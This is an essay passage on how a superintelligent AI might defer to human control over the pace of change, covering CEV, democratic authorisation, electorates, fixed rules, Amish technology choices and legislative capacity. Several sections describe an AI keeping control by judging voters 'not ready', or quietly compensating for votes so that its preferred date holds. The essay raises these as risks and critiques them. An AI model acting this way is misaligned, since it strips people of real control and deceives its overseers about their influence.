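Predicting what people will want can also become circular, because what they want in ten years depends partly on what the AI does now, which is supposed to depend on that prediction. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was still working out how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion.

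His rules for reading the predictions use three measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's wish is, such as a 30% chance she will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is how far her wishes contradict one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her today. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

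Agreement therefore depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also says that it should be easier to break up an agreement than to create one. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies this to animal rights. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since few other people would care much about being allowed to hurt animals.

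The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and distance and spread also weaken positive instructions faster than prohibitions. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The AI can therefore block a change because our distant future selves would object to it, even when their approval would not be enough to start one.

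These rules usually favour a slow pace. Suppose the AI predicts that 40% of people would want change at twice today's pace, 40% would want it at twenty times today's pace, and the rest could go either way. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave both options open. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way. This is often sensible, but people who want the treatment continue to die while the problem is pending.

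The result also depends on what happens if people cannot agree. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which representatives of different views bargain, and a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the talks fail. If 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give that 1% almost anything to avoid the random draw. The fallback matters for pace too. If today's pace continues whenever talks fail, people who like it can keep it by refusing to agree.

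Yudkowsky soon took his rules about agreement out of CEV's starting design and made them optional features of a world that people might choose to live in for a while. He reasoned that a system which requires wide agreement for every large step also requires wide agreement to drop that requirement, so humanity might be stuck with the programmers' choice if they had chosen badly. He wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the starting design completely.

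This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it gives the AI no fixed rule for how much agreement a change of pace needs. The AI still has to predict people's wishes, decide how far into the future to extrapolate them, and judge whether those wishes agree strongly enough. If the first settings produced no coherent answer, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few others, such as extrapolating further or asking its questions in a different order. He limited this search so that nobody could keep trying until they got the answer they wanted. The Arbital page says CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and suggests starting with one that carries out limited tasks.

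### Asking institutions that already exist

An AI that takes orders from existing institutions does not have to invent a list of voters, a deadline or an interim rule. Countries already have electoral rolls and parliamentary calendars, and their current laws stay in force until somebody changes them. This is a good reply to the last step of the regress, because although the AI's first action may lack specific approval, it can follow procedures that people were already using to govern themselves.

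Giving people this authority needs a justification if the AI or a panel of experts would choose better. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic answers, in which the people affected choose the norms for an AI, with "epistocratic" ones, in which moral experts or theories supply them. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single correct answer, so nobody can justify imposing a norm by proving it correct. Defenders of the democratic approach hope to justify a norm politically instead, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

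The experts can reply by using a decision rule made for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view's scores by how likely the view is to be true. Suppose they are choosing between twice and twenty times today's pace of change. They give 60% credence to a view that scores the slower pace at 10 and the faster at 0, and 40% to a view that scores the slower pace at 0 and the faster at 30. The slower pace then has an expected score of 6 and the faster 12, so under this rule the experts should choose the faster pace even though they think it is probably the wrong choice. The rule gives a definite answer only if somebody can measure both views on the same scale, and someone who values tradition may deny that her losses convert into points at all.

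Defenders of democracy sometimes argue that large groups of voters are more likely to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right once the group is large enough. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom meet these conditions, that the theorem could also be applied to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. If most voters went to a superintelligence for advice, their judgments would be even less likely to be independent.

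Steingrüber and Baum think a better argument for democracy is that it might prevent illegitimate coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people by making sure differently aligned AIs are always available. This works for shopping but much less well for the pace of change. Someone who refuses the ageing treatment can't opt out of the new pension laws, and she still has to live under judges and rulers who took it. If one superintelligence controls the pace, she can't switch to another to slow it down.

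Democratic procedures have what Steingrüber and Baum call a "bootstrapping problem". Every vote depends on assumptions that some people may reasonably reject, such as that each person's vote should count equally, and the vote itself cannot justify them. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to guide an AI. They suggest that combining expert judgement with public participation may work best, with safeguards against AI monopolies, but they leave open how to combine the two.

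*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people could authorise a particular use of AI. They would agree in advance on tests that the system must pass, rather than only vote yes or no. For the ageing treatment, voters might require that pension funds can pay everyone for the next ten years. Where people have to choose a number, the paper suggests methods based on the median, the middle value when all answers are in order. If five people want paces of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20, the median is 2, and the fifth person can't raise it by asking for 1,000.

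This gives the AI a clear instruction, but only after someone has decided which people to ask. If two 17-year-olds who want a pace of 20 join the five, the median rises from 2 to 5. Bachmann and colleagues want to include everyone affected and to give some groups more weight at particular stages. They say people should settle these weights democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. But someone would first have to choose the council.

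### Who gets a vote

An electorate can't originally be chosen by a vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. Existing electorates do sometimes enlarge themselves. In 1959 Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour. The second vote corrected the first, but Swiss women had to wait twelve years for it and had no vote in either referendum.

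An electorate can also be a fixed point. Suppose most adults oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, but adults and 16-year-olds together would narrowly support it. Each electorate would then vote to keep itself, so the AI could not use these votes to choose between them. Barbera and Jackson do not face this problem because their model takes the group of voters as given.

The fair-sounding rule of including everyone affected is circular, because the AI would need to know the pace of change before it could list everyone it should ask about it. If the AI releases the treatment now, it affects children who would otherwise have inherited their parents' houses at fifty. If it waits thirty years, it affects people who are not yet born, and many who would have benefited will have died.

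Yudkowsky would begin with all the humans alive when the AI starts, and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He knew that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by fixing the result in advance, because then the programmers would be deciding for humanity. He also strongly disliked giving wiser or kinder people more votes.

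Existing institutions already have rules for who votes, but the rules differ. In the United Nations General Assembly, India and Tuvalu have one vote each, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. If the AI asks governments, it gives great weight to small countries and lets dictators answer for their subjects. If it holds a world referendum, it bypasses elected parliaments. The AI can follow existing law where that law clearly covers a decision, but for a treatment that affects the whole world, it must still choose which institution to obey.

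### Handing over when people are ready

An imperfect start would be easier to accept if the AI's authority were temporary. Yudkowsky says that CEV contains an "intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system", which needs no separate rule. As people learn more and their decisions come closer to their considered wishes, the AI has less reason to overrule them, until their votes decide the outcome.

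This design has an advantage over a fixed period of AI rule, because people gain control as they become able to use it. But someone has to judge how well their decisions match their considered wishes, and in this design the AI does. Suppose it predicts what people would want on reflection about a hundred questions, then holds votes, and the votes match its predictions on seventy. It might conclude that voters are wrong about the other thirty and not yet ready. The results would look the same if the voters were right and the predictions were wrong, so agreement with the AI cannot be the only test of whether people are ready to do without it.

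Yudkowsky's own principles count against letting the AI's makers define readiness. He says programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into an AI's search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". The AI must instead start from people's existing ideas of what it means to be wiser. This limits what the programmers can impose, but the AI still has to predict how those ideas would develop.

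People could test the AI's predictions if it let them win some of the disputed votes. When it predicts that voters will regret a decision, it could carry out the decision anyway, which would give outsiders some evidence about who was right. This would be safest for choices that people can reverse, such as a new school timetable, and most dangerous for choices such as letting a ruler live for centuries. It would also give people practice at making decisions. In the story of Fred and the two boxes, Yudkowsky lists letting Fred make his own mistakes as one way to help, because it might teach him to choose more carefully. If the AI prevented every serious mistake while it waited for people to vote more carefully, they might take much longer to learn how.

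The pace also affects how ready people appear. At twenty times today's pace, voters would constantly face questions about inventions they had barely heard of. They would often vote badly, so the AI would keep control and the pace might stay at twenty. At twice today's pace, the same people might understand the questions, vote well and take over within a generation. An AI that wanted people to take over should therefore count the delay to their independence as a disadvantage of going fast. Otherwise, it could honestly report every year that they were not ready, without noticing that its own pace was the reason.

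The law ends parents' authority over their children at a fixed age, even though some 17-year-olds have better judgement than some 40-year-olds. Parents cannot postpone that date by deciding that their child needs a few more years. Before an AI receives authority over the pace of change, a parliament could similarly set a date for that authority to end. The AI would then not decide when people were ready, although the date might turn out to be ten years too early or too late.

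## Fixed rules and letting people choose their own speed

An AI with authority over the pace of change could set a few rules that everyone understands, such as "an approved treatment reaches clinics three years after approval", and otherwise let people change as fast or as slowly as they like. Yudkowsky suggests something similar in *Free to Optimize*, an essay on how a very powerful helper could avoid running people's lives.

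Yudkowsky's model is the courts. Judges follow earlier rulings even when they know more than their predecessors did, and he once took this for misplaced respect for the past. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what a court will do. On this view, while an engineer's job is to find the best design, a judge's job is to keep the law predictable so that other people can pursue their own aims.

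### A gift of $250 and a gift of a million

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own work. Its goal is for him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250 and leaves, and he earns the rest as forecast. By one way of counting, he made 99.975% of the money himself. But if he had been going to do no work, the AI would have forecast that and given him the whole million.

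Now suppose a different AI gives him a flat million, whatever he is going to earn.

| What he earns | Total if the AI tops him up to a million | Total if the AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it leaves him more control over how rich he becomes, because every dollar he earns adds a dollar to his total. The AI that tops him up gives him a dollar less for every dollar it expects him to earn. His control doesn't depend on the size of the gift. If an AI gave him a million dollars because it wanted him to end up with exactly $1,999,750, he would again have no control over the total.

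The obvious reply is that the man's work does matter, because the AI has left and he will have $250 if he stops working the next morning. Yudkowsky answers that the AI chose its gift by predicting the man's decision, so we should ask what it would have given a man who was going to stop working. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a dispute in decision theory about how to choose when someone has already acted on a prediction of your choice. People who disagree about that problem may also disagree about this one.

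A reader of the essay objected that the man still chooses between a life of work and a life of idleness, and asked why he would mind how the AI chose its gift if he doesn't mind how he came by his money. The objection is fair if he cares mainly about how he spends his days. It is less convincing when people vote on the date of a change, because then the AI has determined what they were trying to decide.

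### The same test for pace

Suppose a country votes on how long to review a treatment for ageing. A short review would end in 2032 and a long one in 2037, and the AI would then have to build clinics. The AI thinks 2040 is the best year for the treatment to arrive, so it would spend eight years building the clinics after a short review and three after a long one. It would obey the vote, but the treatment would arrive in 2040 either way. If the AI always took three years to build the clinics, the vote would decide whether the treatment arrived in 2035 or 2040.

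People control the pace of change only if a different decision by them would have led to a different pace, given how the AI responds to decisions. The AI can wait for the result of the vote and then adjust how it builds, so it doesn't need to predict the vote, and Newcomb's problem doesn't arise.

The direction and size of the effect matter too. If an AI did the opposite of what every vote asked for, the date would depend on the vote, but nobody would say the voters were in control. If the short review led to 2039 and the long one to 2040, a five-year difference in the choice would move the date by only one year. Another reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested comparing the difference in outcomes with the difference in actions. By that measure, voters in this case would have about a fifth of the influence they thought they had. The test applies to the electorate as a whole, because a single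 vote among millions almost never changes the result of even a fair referendum.

The test is hard to apply because people see only the date that follows the vote they held. Comparing countries would help. If twelve countries chose reviews of very different lengths and all got the treatment in 2040, the AI would probably be compensating for the differences. An AI could pass the test and still steer how people vote.

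### A few stable rules

An AI that keeps to a fixed three-year rule cannot compensate in this way. Yudkowsky compares such rules to gravity. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so instead of praying for it to ignore their aeroplanes, they learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. He suggests that a superintelligence could give people a world with better rules of this kind and then leave them alone. In his plan for CEV, he adds that the rules should be universal and few enough for people to learn them all in a reasonable time. He thinks modern law fails badly by this standard, since nobody can know all of it.

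A three-year rule would let a pension fund start revising its contracts on the day of the vote. It would also spare people from having to persuade the AI that they deserve its help. One reader of *Free to Optimize* compared this to unemployment benefit, and preferred paying a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks over having an official decide whether more money would only encourage laziness.

But a rule can be stable and simple without giving people any control, such as "Every treatment arrives in 2040, however people vote." Even a good rule will be cruel to some people. If the 88-year-old woman is going to die two months before the three years are up, the rule doesn't allow an exception for her, although the AI could easily make one. If it does, others will ask for exceptions too, and the AI will soon be deciding case by case again.

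Limiting an AI to what people can understand may also prevent it from giving the most useful help. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one of his stories, a fungus is killing the ants, and the humans may take only actions ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. A rule about timing is less restrictive, because people can understand "three years after approval" without understanding a treatment's chemistry. But they still have to vote on the treatment, and if nobody could explain an invention's effects to them, they would have to reject it or approve it blindly.

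### People who want to go very fast

A three-year rule still sets one pace for a whole country. The AI could instead let each person choose their own, but one reader of *Amputation of Destiny* expected that somebody would always want to go "really really fast". Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had thought of this. If some people can gain power as fast as they like, others may have to speed up to keep up with them. He suggested that an AI could fence off people who grow too fast, or slow down their experience of time.

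Slowing down someone's experience requires a mind that can run at different speeds, as a mind on a computer might. Suppose a woman wants to double her abilities every year she experiences, while her neighbours want to double theirs every twenty years. If the AI runs her mind at a twentieth of their speed, each year she experiences takes twenty calendar years, so she gets the doubling she wants without advancing faster than they do.

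Other readers were not satisfied. One thought everybody would want to experience as much time as possible, so the woman would feel she was losing nineteen years out of every twenty. Another expected society to splinter, because how fast people run limits whom they can interact with. If a mother ran at a twentieth of her son's speed, an hour's conversation for her would take most of his day.

### How the fast change the world of the slow

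Without fences, people who go fast can change everyone else's lives without doing anything hostile. Suppose a group with 0.1% of the world economy adopts every invention at once and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 2% a year. After *t* years, the group's share of the economy is

0.001 × 2^*t* / (0.001 × 2^*t* + 0.999 × 1.02^*t*)

| Years | Group's share of the economy |
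|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 15 | 96% |

For the first five years, many people would hardly notice the group's growth. By the tenth year, the group's output would have grown about a thousandfold and everyone else's by 22%, and the group would pass half of the world economy a few months later. A smaller start would make little difference, since a group that began with 0.01% would reach half less than four years later than this one. The growth rate matters much more. If the group grew by 4% a year instead of doubling, it would need about 350 years to reach half.

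The slow majority is 22% richer after ten years, but some of the things it needs, such as land, are in fixed supply. If everyone spends the same share of their income on renting land, the majority goes from renting 99.9% of the land to renting 54%. The fast group could also outspend most governments on lobbying, lawyers or weapons, and so could overpower the people who chose to keep their old way of life.

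Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leading country could dominate all others in this way, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. In its scenario, AI and robots let a country turn its output into more labour, so bigger economies grow faster and the leader might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. The analysis is tentative and identifies several obstacles. If the other countries trade with one another, the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. They can also copy its inventions, and stopping them would take a large, well-coordinated effort.

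Copying is the most serious of these obstacles, but it does little to help people who want to go slowly, because keeping up by copying would mean giving up the pace they chose. Trade might not protect them either. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a large enough head start, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A slow majority that saw the numbers for year eight might well consider an attack or an embargo.

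Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the fast group could leave the land alone and expand into space. That would reduce the pressure on the slow group for a while. But if the slow group's grandchildren decided to go into space, they might find that the fast group had already claimed most of what was there.

### Letting AIs do the competing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests separating deliberation from competition. People would have AI systems earn money for them and keep them safe while they worked out, at their own speed, what they wanted. Later they would tell the AIs how to use what the AIs had gained. If everyone in the slow majority had such an AI, and these AIs did as well as the fast group's, the fast group would still have 0.1% of the economy after ten years, and the majority could go on living much as before.

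This would protect people's shares of the economy but would not keep the world around them the same. Even for people who wanted a quiet life, their AIs would have to double the number of factories and power stations every year, and these would need space.

Christiano sees other difficulties. People need to talk to each other to deliberate, but talking also lets them manipulate each other, so an AI cannot shield them from all persuasion without also shielding them from good arguments. Two people who do not know which of them will become more powerful have good reason to promise each other respect, but if they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, they may find out who has won before they have agreed on anything. He also worries that without competition, which now acts as a check on bad thinking, some groups might hold on to foolish ideas for much longer.

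A single well-meaning superintelligence could guarantee everyone's share before talks began. But that guarantee would be a common rule that even people who wanted to go fast would have to obey.

### How the Amish set their own pace

The Amish, a Christian group who travel by horse and buggy, have kept to their own pace while the society around them changes much faster. In 2015 more than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and Canada, in almost 2,200 church districts of roughly sixteen to twenty households each. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes how they decide about technology. Twice a year, before communion, the members of each district review their *Ordnung*, the rules on matters including what they may own and where they may use it. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Between reviews, people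 try new devices, and after some months or years the district may accept a device or ask its owners to give it up.

The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. Elizabethtown College explains that they fear cars, for example, would pull people apart by letting them travel too far. But they often let people use things they aren't allowed to own, so someone who can't own a car can still hire a driver.

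Amish decisions about telephones show how this works over time. Households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them together in 1910 after quarrels over gossip. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, and the phones might have spread further if they had not gained cameras and internet access. Some districts have since asked members to exchange them for cordless phones that connect through a wireless box and cannot send texts. Elsewhere, according to The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, people argued over a "black-box phone", a landline phone that uses the mobile network and runs off a car's cigarette lighter.

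The Amish pass the counterfactual test for real control over their pace. They removed telephones from their homes after deciding against them, and groups that made other decisions live differently. Donald Kraybill, who studies the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that the 40 Amish affiliations often reach different conclusions about technology.

The outside world still affects the Amish. Nolt reports that more Amish business owners came to see phones as essential during and after the 2009 recession, when competition over customer service increased. The Amish also depend on their neighbours' tolerance. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend high school. The economy around them has grown by roughly 3% a year over the past century, so their survival is good evidence that a slow community can live beside a somewhat faster one, but weak evidence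 that it could live beside one whose economy doubles every year.

A community's pace may also not suit all its members. In 2014, Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman to warn their teenagers about phones with internet access, although many of the parents had mobile phones themselves. If a village voted against the treatment for ageing, an 88-year-old who wanted it would have to leave home to get it, and a child could not leave.

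### Why Yudkowsky would start with a collective rule

Someone must therefore decide which groups may set their own pace and how far that pace binds their members. Yudkowsky thinks this should begin as a decision for humanity as a whole. In the plan for CEV, he rejects starting with an AI that gives each individual their own wish. He argues that a collective can later decide to let individuals go their own way, but that giving everyone separate powers from the start is "a one-way hatch", because nobody could then rewrite the rules for how those powers interact, and any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last for ever.

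The growth calculation shows how this could happen with the pace of change. If the AI lets everybody choose their own speed from the first day, ten years later a group with 46% of the economy has strong reasons to refuse a limit. But people can vote to relax a common limit the year after the AI starts with one.

A self-described libertarian reader objected that CEV could coerce individuals, whereas he did not want to impose his views on anyone. Yudkowsky replied that building libertarianism into the AI would also be a choice made for all of humanity. He admitted that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct, and said he would favour an individual start if it could later give way to a collective approach but the reverse were impossible.

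So his case depends on people being able to undo a collective start. But the majority that can grant individual choice can also keep refusing it, and granting it later would not help people who had died of ageing while they waited. This makes the argument strongest for changes that shift power permanently, such as letting one group double its economy every year. It is weaker for a medical treatment if later laws can repair most of its effects on other people.

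### Who may revise the rules

If the AI can revise the rules by itself, people lose control of the pace again. After people vote for the short review, it could change the time for building clinics from three years to eight. CEV is vulnerable to this problem because Yudkowsky wanted an AI that predicts what people will regret: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." That might prevent some terrible mistakes, but a pension fund cannot plan around a rule that changes whenever the AI predicts regret.

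Some rules might be impossible to revise. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a Bill of Rights, and that it might bind every later system even if people changed their minds. He refused to write one into the starting design because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. An assembly that drafted permanent rules in the AI's first year might do no better.

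If people can revise the rules, they need a timetable, and no timetable will suit everyone. The Amish review their rules every six months, but to someone whose mind ran a hundred times faster than ours, six months would feel like fifty years. People who thought that fast might also have almost half of the economy but only a thousandth of the votes, so the majority could easily outvote them but would find it hard to restrain them. A country with a three-year rule could reasonably review it every year but apply any change only to treatments that voters have not yet approved. Patients and pension funds could then rely on the dates they had already received, and the country would not have to keep a bad rule for long.

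## How many proposals laws and votes can ratify

A country can easily review one rule a year. Keeping up with a superintelligence's proposals would be much harder. If the AI waits for people to ratify every change, it can make changes no faster than they ratify them.

### Proposals in a queue

Proposals awaiting ratification form a queue. Suppose *a* proposals arrive each year and a legislature can decide *c* of them. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* years is (*a* − *c*) × *t*.

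A legislature that worked 1,600 hours a year and took up 150 measures would have about 10.7 hours for each one's hearings, amendments, debate and votes. If the AI started sending it 3,000 measures a year, the legislature could spend 32 minutes on each, or keep spending 10.7 hours and fall behind by 2,850 measures a year.

| Measures proposed a year | Time for each if the legislature decides them all | Backlog after ten years if each gets 10.7 hours |
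|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.7 hours | 0 |
| 300 | 5.3 hours | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | 64 minutes | 13,500 |
| 3,000 | 32 minutes | 28,500 |

In the last row, a measure that joins the queue after one year waits 19 years for a decision, and one that joins after ten years waits 190 years.

Waits can be long even when the legislature has enough time for every proposal, because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) years, where *c* is the number of proposals the legislature can decide in a year and *a* is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 150, that is 12 days if 120 arrive each year, five weeks if 140 arrive, and a full year if 149 arrive. Real parliaments plan their calendars, so these figures are only illustrative, but a parliament with a nearly full calendar has little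 room for unexpected proposals.

The legislature could sit for longer or divide the work among committees. Committees can hold hearings at the same time, but every member still votes on the result and has to trust most of the other committees' work. Somebody must also check how the measures fit together. There are about 11,000 pairs among 150 measures and 4.5 million among 3,000. Most pairs are unrelated, but some affect each other, such as a new pension age and a new inheritance law.

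Putting the important measures first would help more. If ten of the 3,000 matter far more than the rest, the legislature can spend 100 hours on each and still have 600 hours left. But if the legislators don't have time to read all 3,000, the AI will probably pick the ten.

### How much real institutions decide

The US Congress enacted 344 laws in the two-year term that began in 2019, 362 in the next and 274 in the one after, according to the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*. The present Congress had enacted 149 by 23 November 2026, including 77 that the Archives' *Public Laws* lists for its second year.

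The imaginary legislature's 1,600 hours are close to the real figure. The Senate and the House together sat for about 1,500 hours in 2023, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024), and for about 1,395 in 2024, according to its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). These totals leave out committee work, where members do much of the detailed reading. They also overstate the floor time available, since a bill has to pass both chambers.

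The number of laws is a crude measure of how much Congress decides. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 240 laws for 2024, which fill 3,236 pages. One law on water projects fills 240 pages, while another that raised the pensions of many retired public employees fills two.

In the European Union, most laws must be approved by both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the term from 2019 to 2024, when the two bodies jointly adopted 415 laws. On average, a law took 20 months from proposal to signature. Urgent laws, many of them about Brexit or the pandemic, averaged 1.7 months, and the rest averaged 24. The number of laws adopted in each five-year term since 1999 has stayed between 401 and 495, although the Union has grown from 15 countries to 27.

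We can use these figures to estimate what a flood of proposals would do. In a steady queue, the number of items in progress equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years each one takes (Little's law). For the EU, 83 laws a year at 20 months each gives about 138 in progress. The European Parliament (2024) counted 119 unfinished proposals near the end of that term, so the estimate is reasonable.

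Suppose the AI's inventions require ten times as many laws, or 830 a year. If each still took 20 months, the EU would have to work on almost 1,400 at once. If it could still work on only 138 at once, it would have to finish each in two months, about as long as an urgent law takes now. Parliament accepted that speed during the pandemic because nearly everyone agreed there was an emergency, and it admits that the need for speed "sometimes compromised full democratic scrutiny".

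Referendums can decide even fewer proposals. Swiss citizens vote on national questions up to four Sundays a year. They decided three questions in 2023 and twelve in 2024. If they had to decide 3,000 a year, each of the four ballots would have 750 questions.

Constitutions are usually the slowest to change, though the time varies widely. In 1971, states took 100 days to ratify the 26th Amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18. The 27th, on congressional pay, took more than 202 years, but no other successful amendment has taken more than four years.

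Slowness can be useful. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that societies have layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions beneath faster laws, policies and fashions. This lets people monitor and correct the faster layers, but they lose control if the speeds differ too much. He also argues that decisions cannot rationally come faster than the information they depend on. If it takes five years to learn how people who no longer age spend their savings, a parliament cannot find out sooner by working longer hours.

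### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the negotiators had to work out rules for general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had barely covered. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act in June 2024, about 38 months after the proposal.

Its duties were to take effect in stages. Most of those for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, a few days before the deadline. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, so some duties will start more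 than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

More working hours might not have helped much, because some of the time went on disagreement between governments and some on standards that other bodies had to write. A queue model that counts only a legislature's hours therefore overestimates how fast a contested law can move.

The delay also had little effect on how fast AI spread. Companies did not need approval under the Act to release chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people were using them before most of its rules applied. But if the treatment for ageing needed a law before anyone could have it, a 38-month delay in passing that law would delay the treatment too, and more than 130 million people would die of ageing in the meantime.

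### Delays, bundles and unread bills

An overloaded institution can let proposals wait. Members of the US Congress introduced 7,121 measures in 2024, and 1,294 passed, according to the Congressional Record, many of them resolutions that never become law. Most of the others died without a vote when the term ended. The EU's law on women's seats on company boards was stuck in the Council for ten years. Delay gives control of the pace to people who are content with current law and to the leaders who choose which proposals are considered. It also protects everyone else from many bad ideas, which is one reason few people complain that Congress doesn't vote on every measure.

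Legislatures can also combine many proposals into one vote. In December 2020 the US Congress passed an appropriations act of 5,593 pages. It funded the government, paid for pandemic relief, banned many surprise medical bills, created a regulator for horse racing and authorised two new museums. Leaders released the full text on the afternoon of 21 December, and both chambers passed it that day, although reading it at two minutes a page would have taken 186 hours.

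Members knew something about the act, because committees had worked on parts of it for months and members had summaries and colleagues they trusted. But hardly anyone could have checked the whole text, so the drafters and negotiators largely controlled what it contained. The party leaders controlled the pace, because they decided what went into the bundle and when the vote was held. A member who wanted the relief payments but not the horse-racing regulator had to vote for both or neither.

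The EU now bundles legislation deliberately. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counts more than 400 initiatives announced by the current Commission and separately tracks the "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once. One package included the postponement of the AI Act's duties. Bundling saves time when the parts belong together, as pension and inheritance rules for people who no longer age would. It is harder to defend when the parts are unrelated.

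Voters can't ask a committee to read the ballot for them. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, studied how long ballots affect voters. The number of local questions varied from place to place, so some voters reached the same contest after more decisions than others. Those voters were more likely to skip it or take a shortcut, such as choosing the first candidate listed or voting for the status quo. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this "choice fatigue" there would have been 8% fewer abstentions and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

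An AI that put everything to a referendum would therefore slow the pace of change just by asking so many questions. The study covered only ordinary ballots, so it gives no direct evidence about one with 750 questions, where most people might stop voting altogether and leave the few who continued to decide for everyone.

### Delegation and silence

A legislature can also pass a broad law and leave the details to someone else. In the EU, the Commission supplements or amends the less essential parts of a law through "delegated acts". The European Parliament received 166 of these in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next and 901 in the term after that, more than twice the number of laws it passed. Much of the growth came from delegated acts replacing an older procedure, so it isn't simply a response to overload. But the EU, which passes between 80 and 100 laws a year, does put most of its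 detailed rules in delegated acts.

Delegation gives control of the pace to whoever fills in the details. A parliament could sensibly let the AI set the dose of the ageing treatment. If it also left the delivery schedule to the AI as just another technical detail, then while doses were scarce, the AI would decide whether an 88-year-old got hers in March or in two years, when she might be dead.

In emergencies, governments can bypass parliament. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt certain economic measures without Parliament's agreement. The Commission made 14 proposals under it between 2020 and 2023, far more than in the previous decade. Parliament's committees complained that they often didn't learn why the Commission had chosen this route or what the Council had changed. An AI that kept producing new things could repeatedly give governments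 reasons to declare an emergency.

In the EU, silence can also count as consent, because a delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set time. Parliament objected to 16 between the end of 2009 and 2024, less than 1% of those it received. The Commission may draft them carefully because it knows Parliament could object, or members may have had no time to look at them. We can't tell which from the number of objections.

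Switzerland has a version of this for citizens. Most new federal laws take effect without a popular vote unless opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. At today's rate, campaigners can monitor every new law. If parliament passed 3,000 laws a year, more than 800 would be open to challenge at any given time, and each campaign would need its own 50,000 signatures.

The rule for undecided proposals affects the pace of change more than the other responses do, even if people's rights on paper stay the same. If undecided proposals wait, changes can't take effect faster than people decide, but if silence counts as consent, changes take effect as fast as the AI proposes them, except for the few that somebody blocks.

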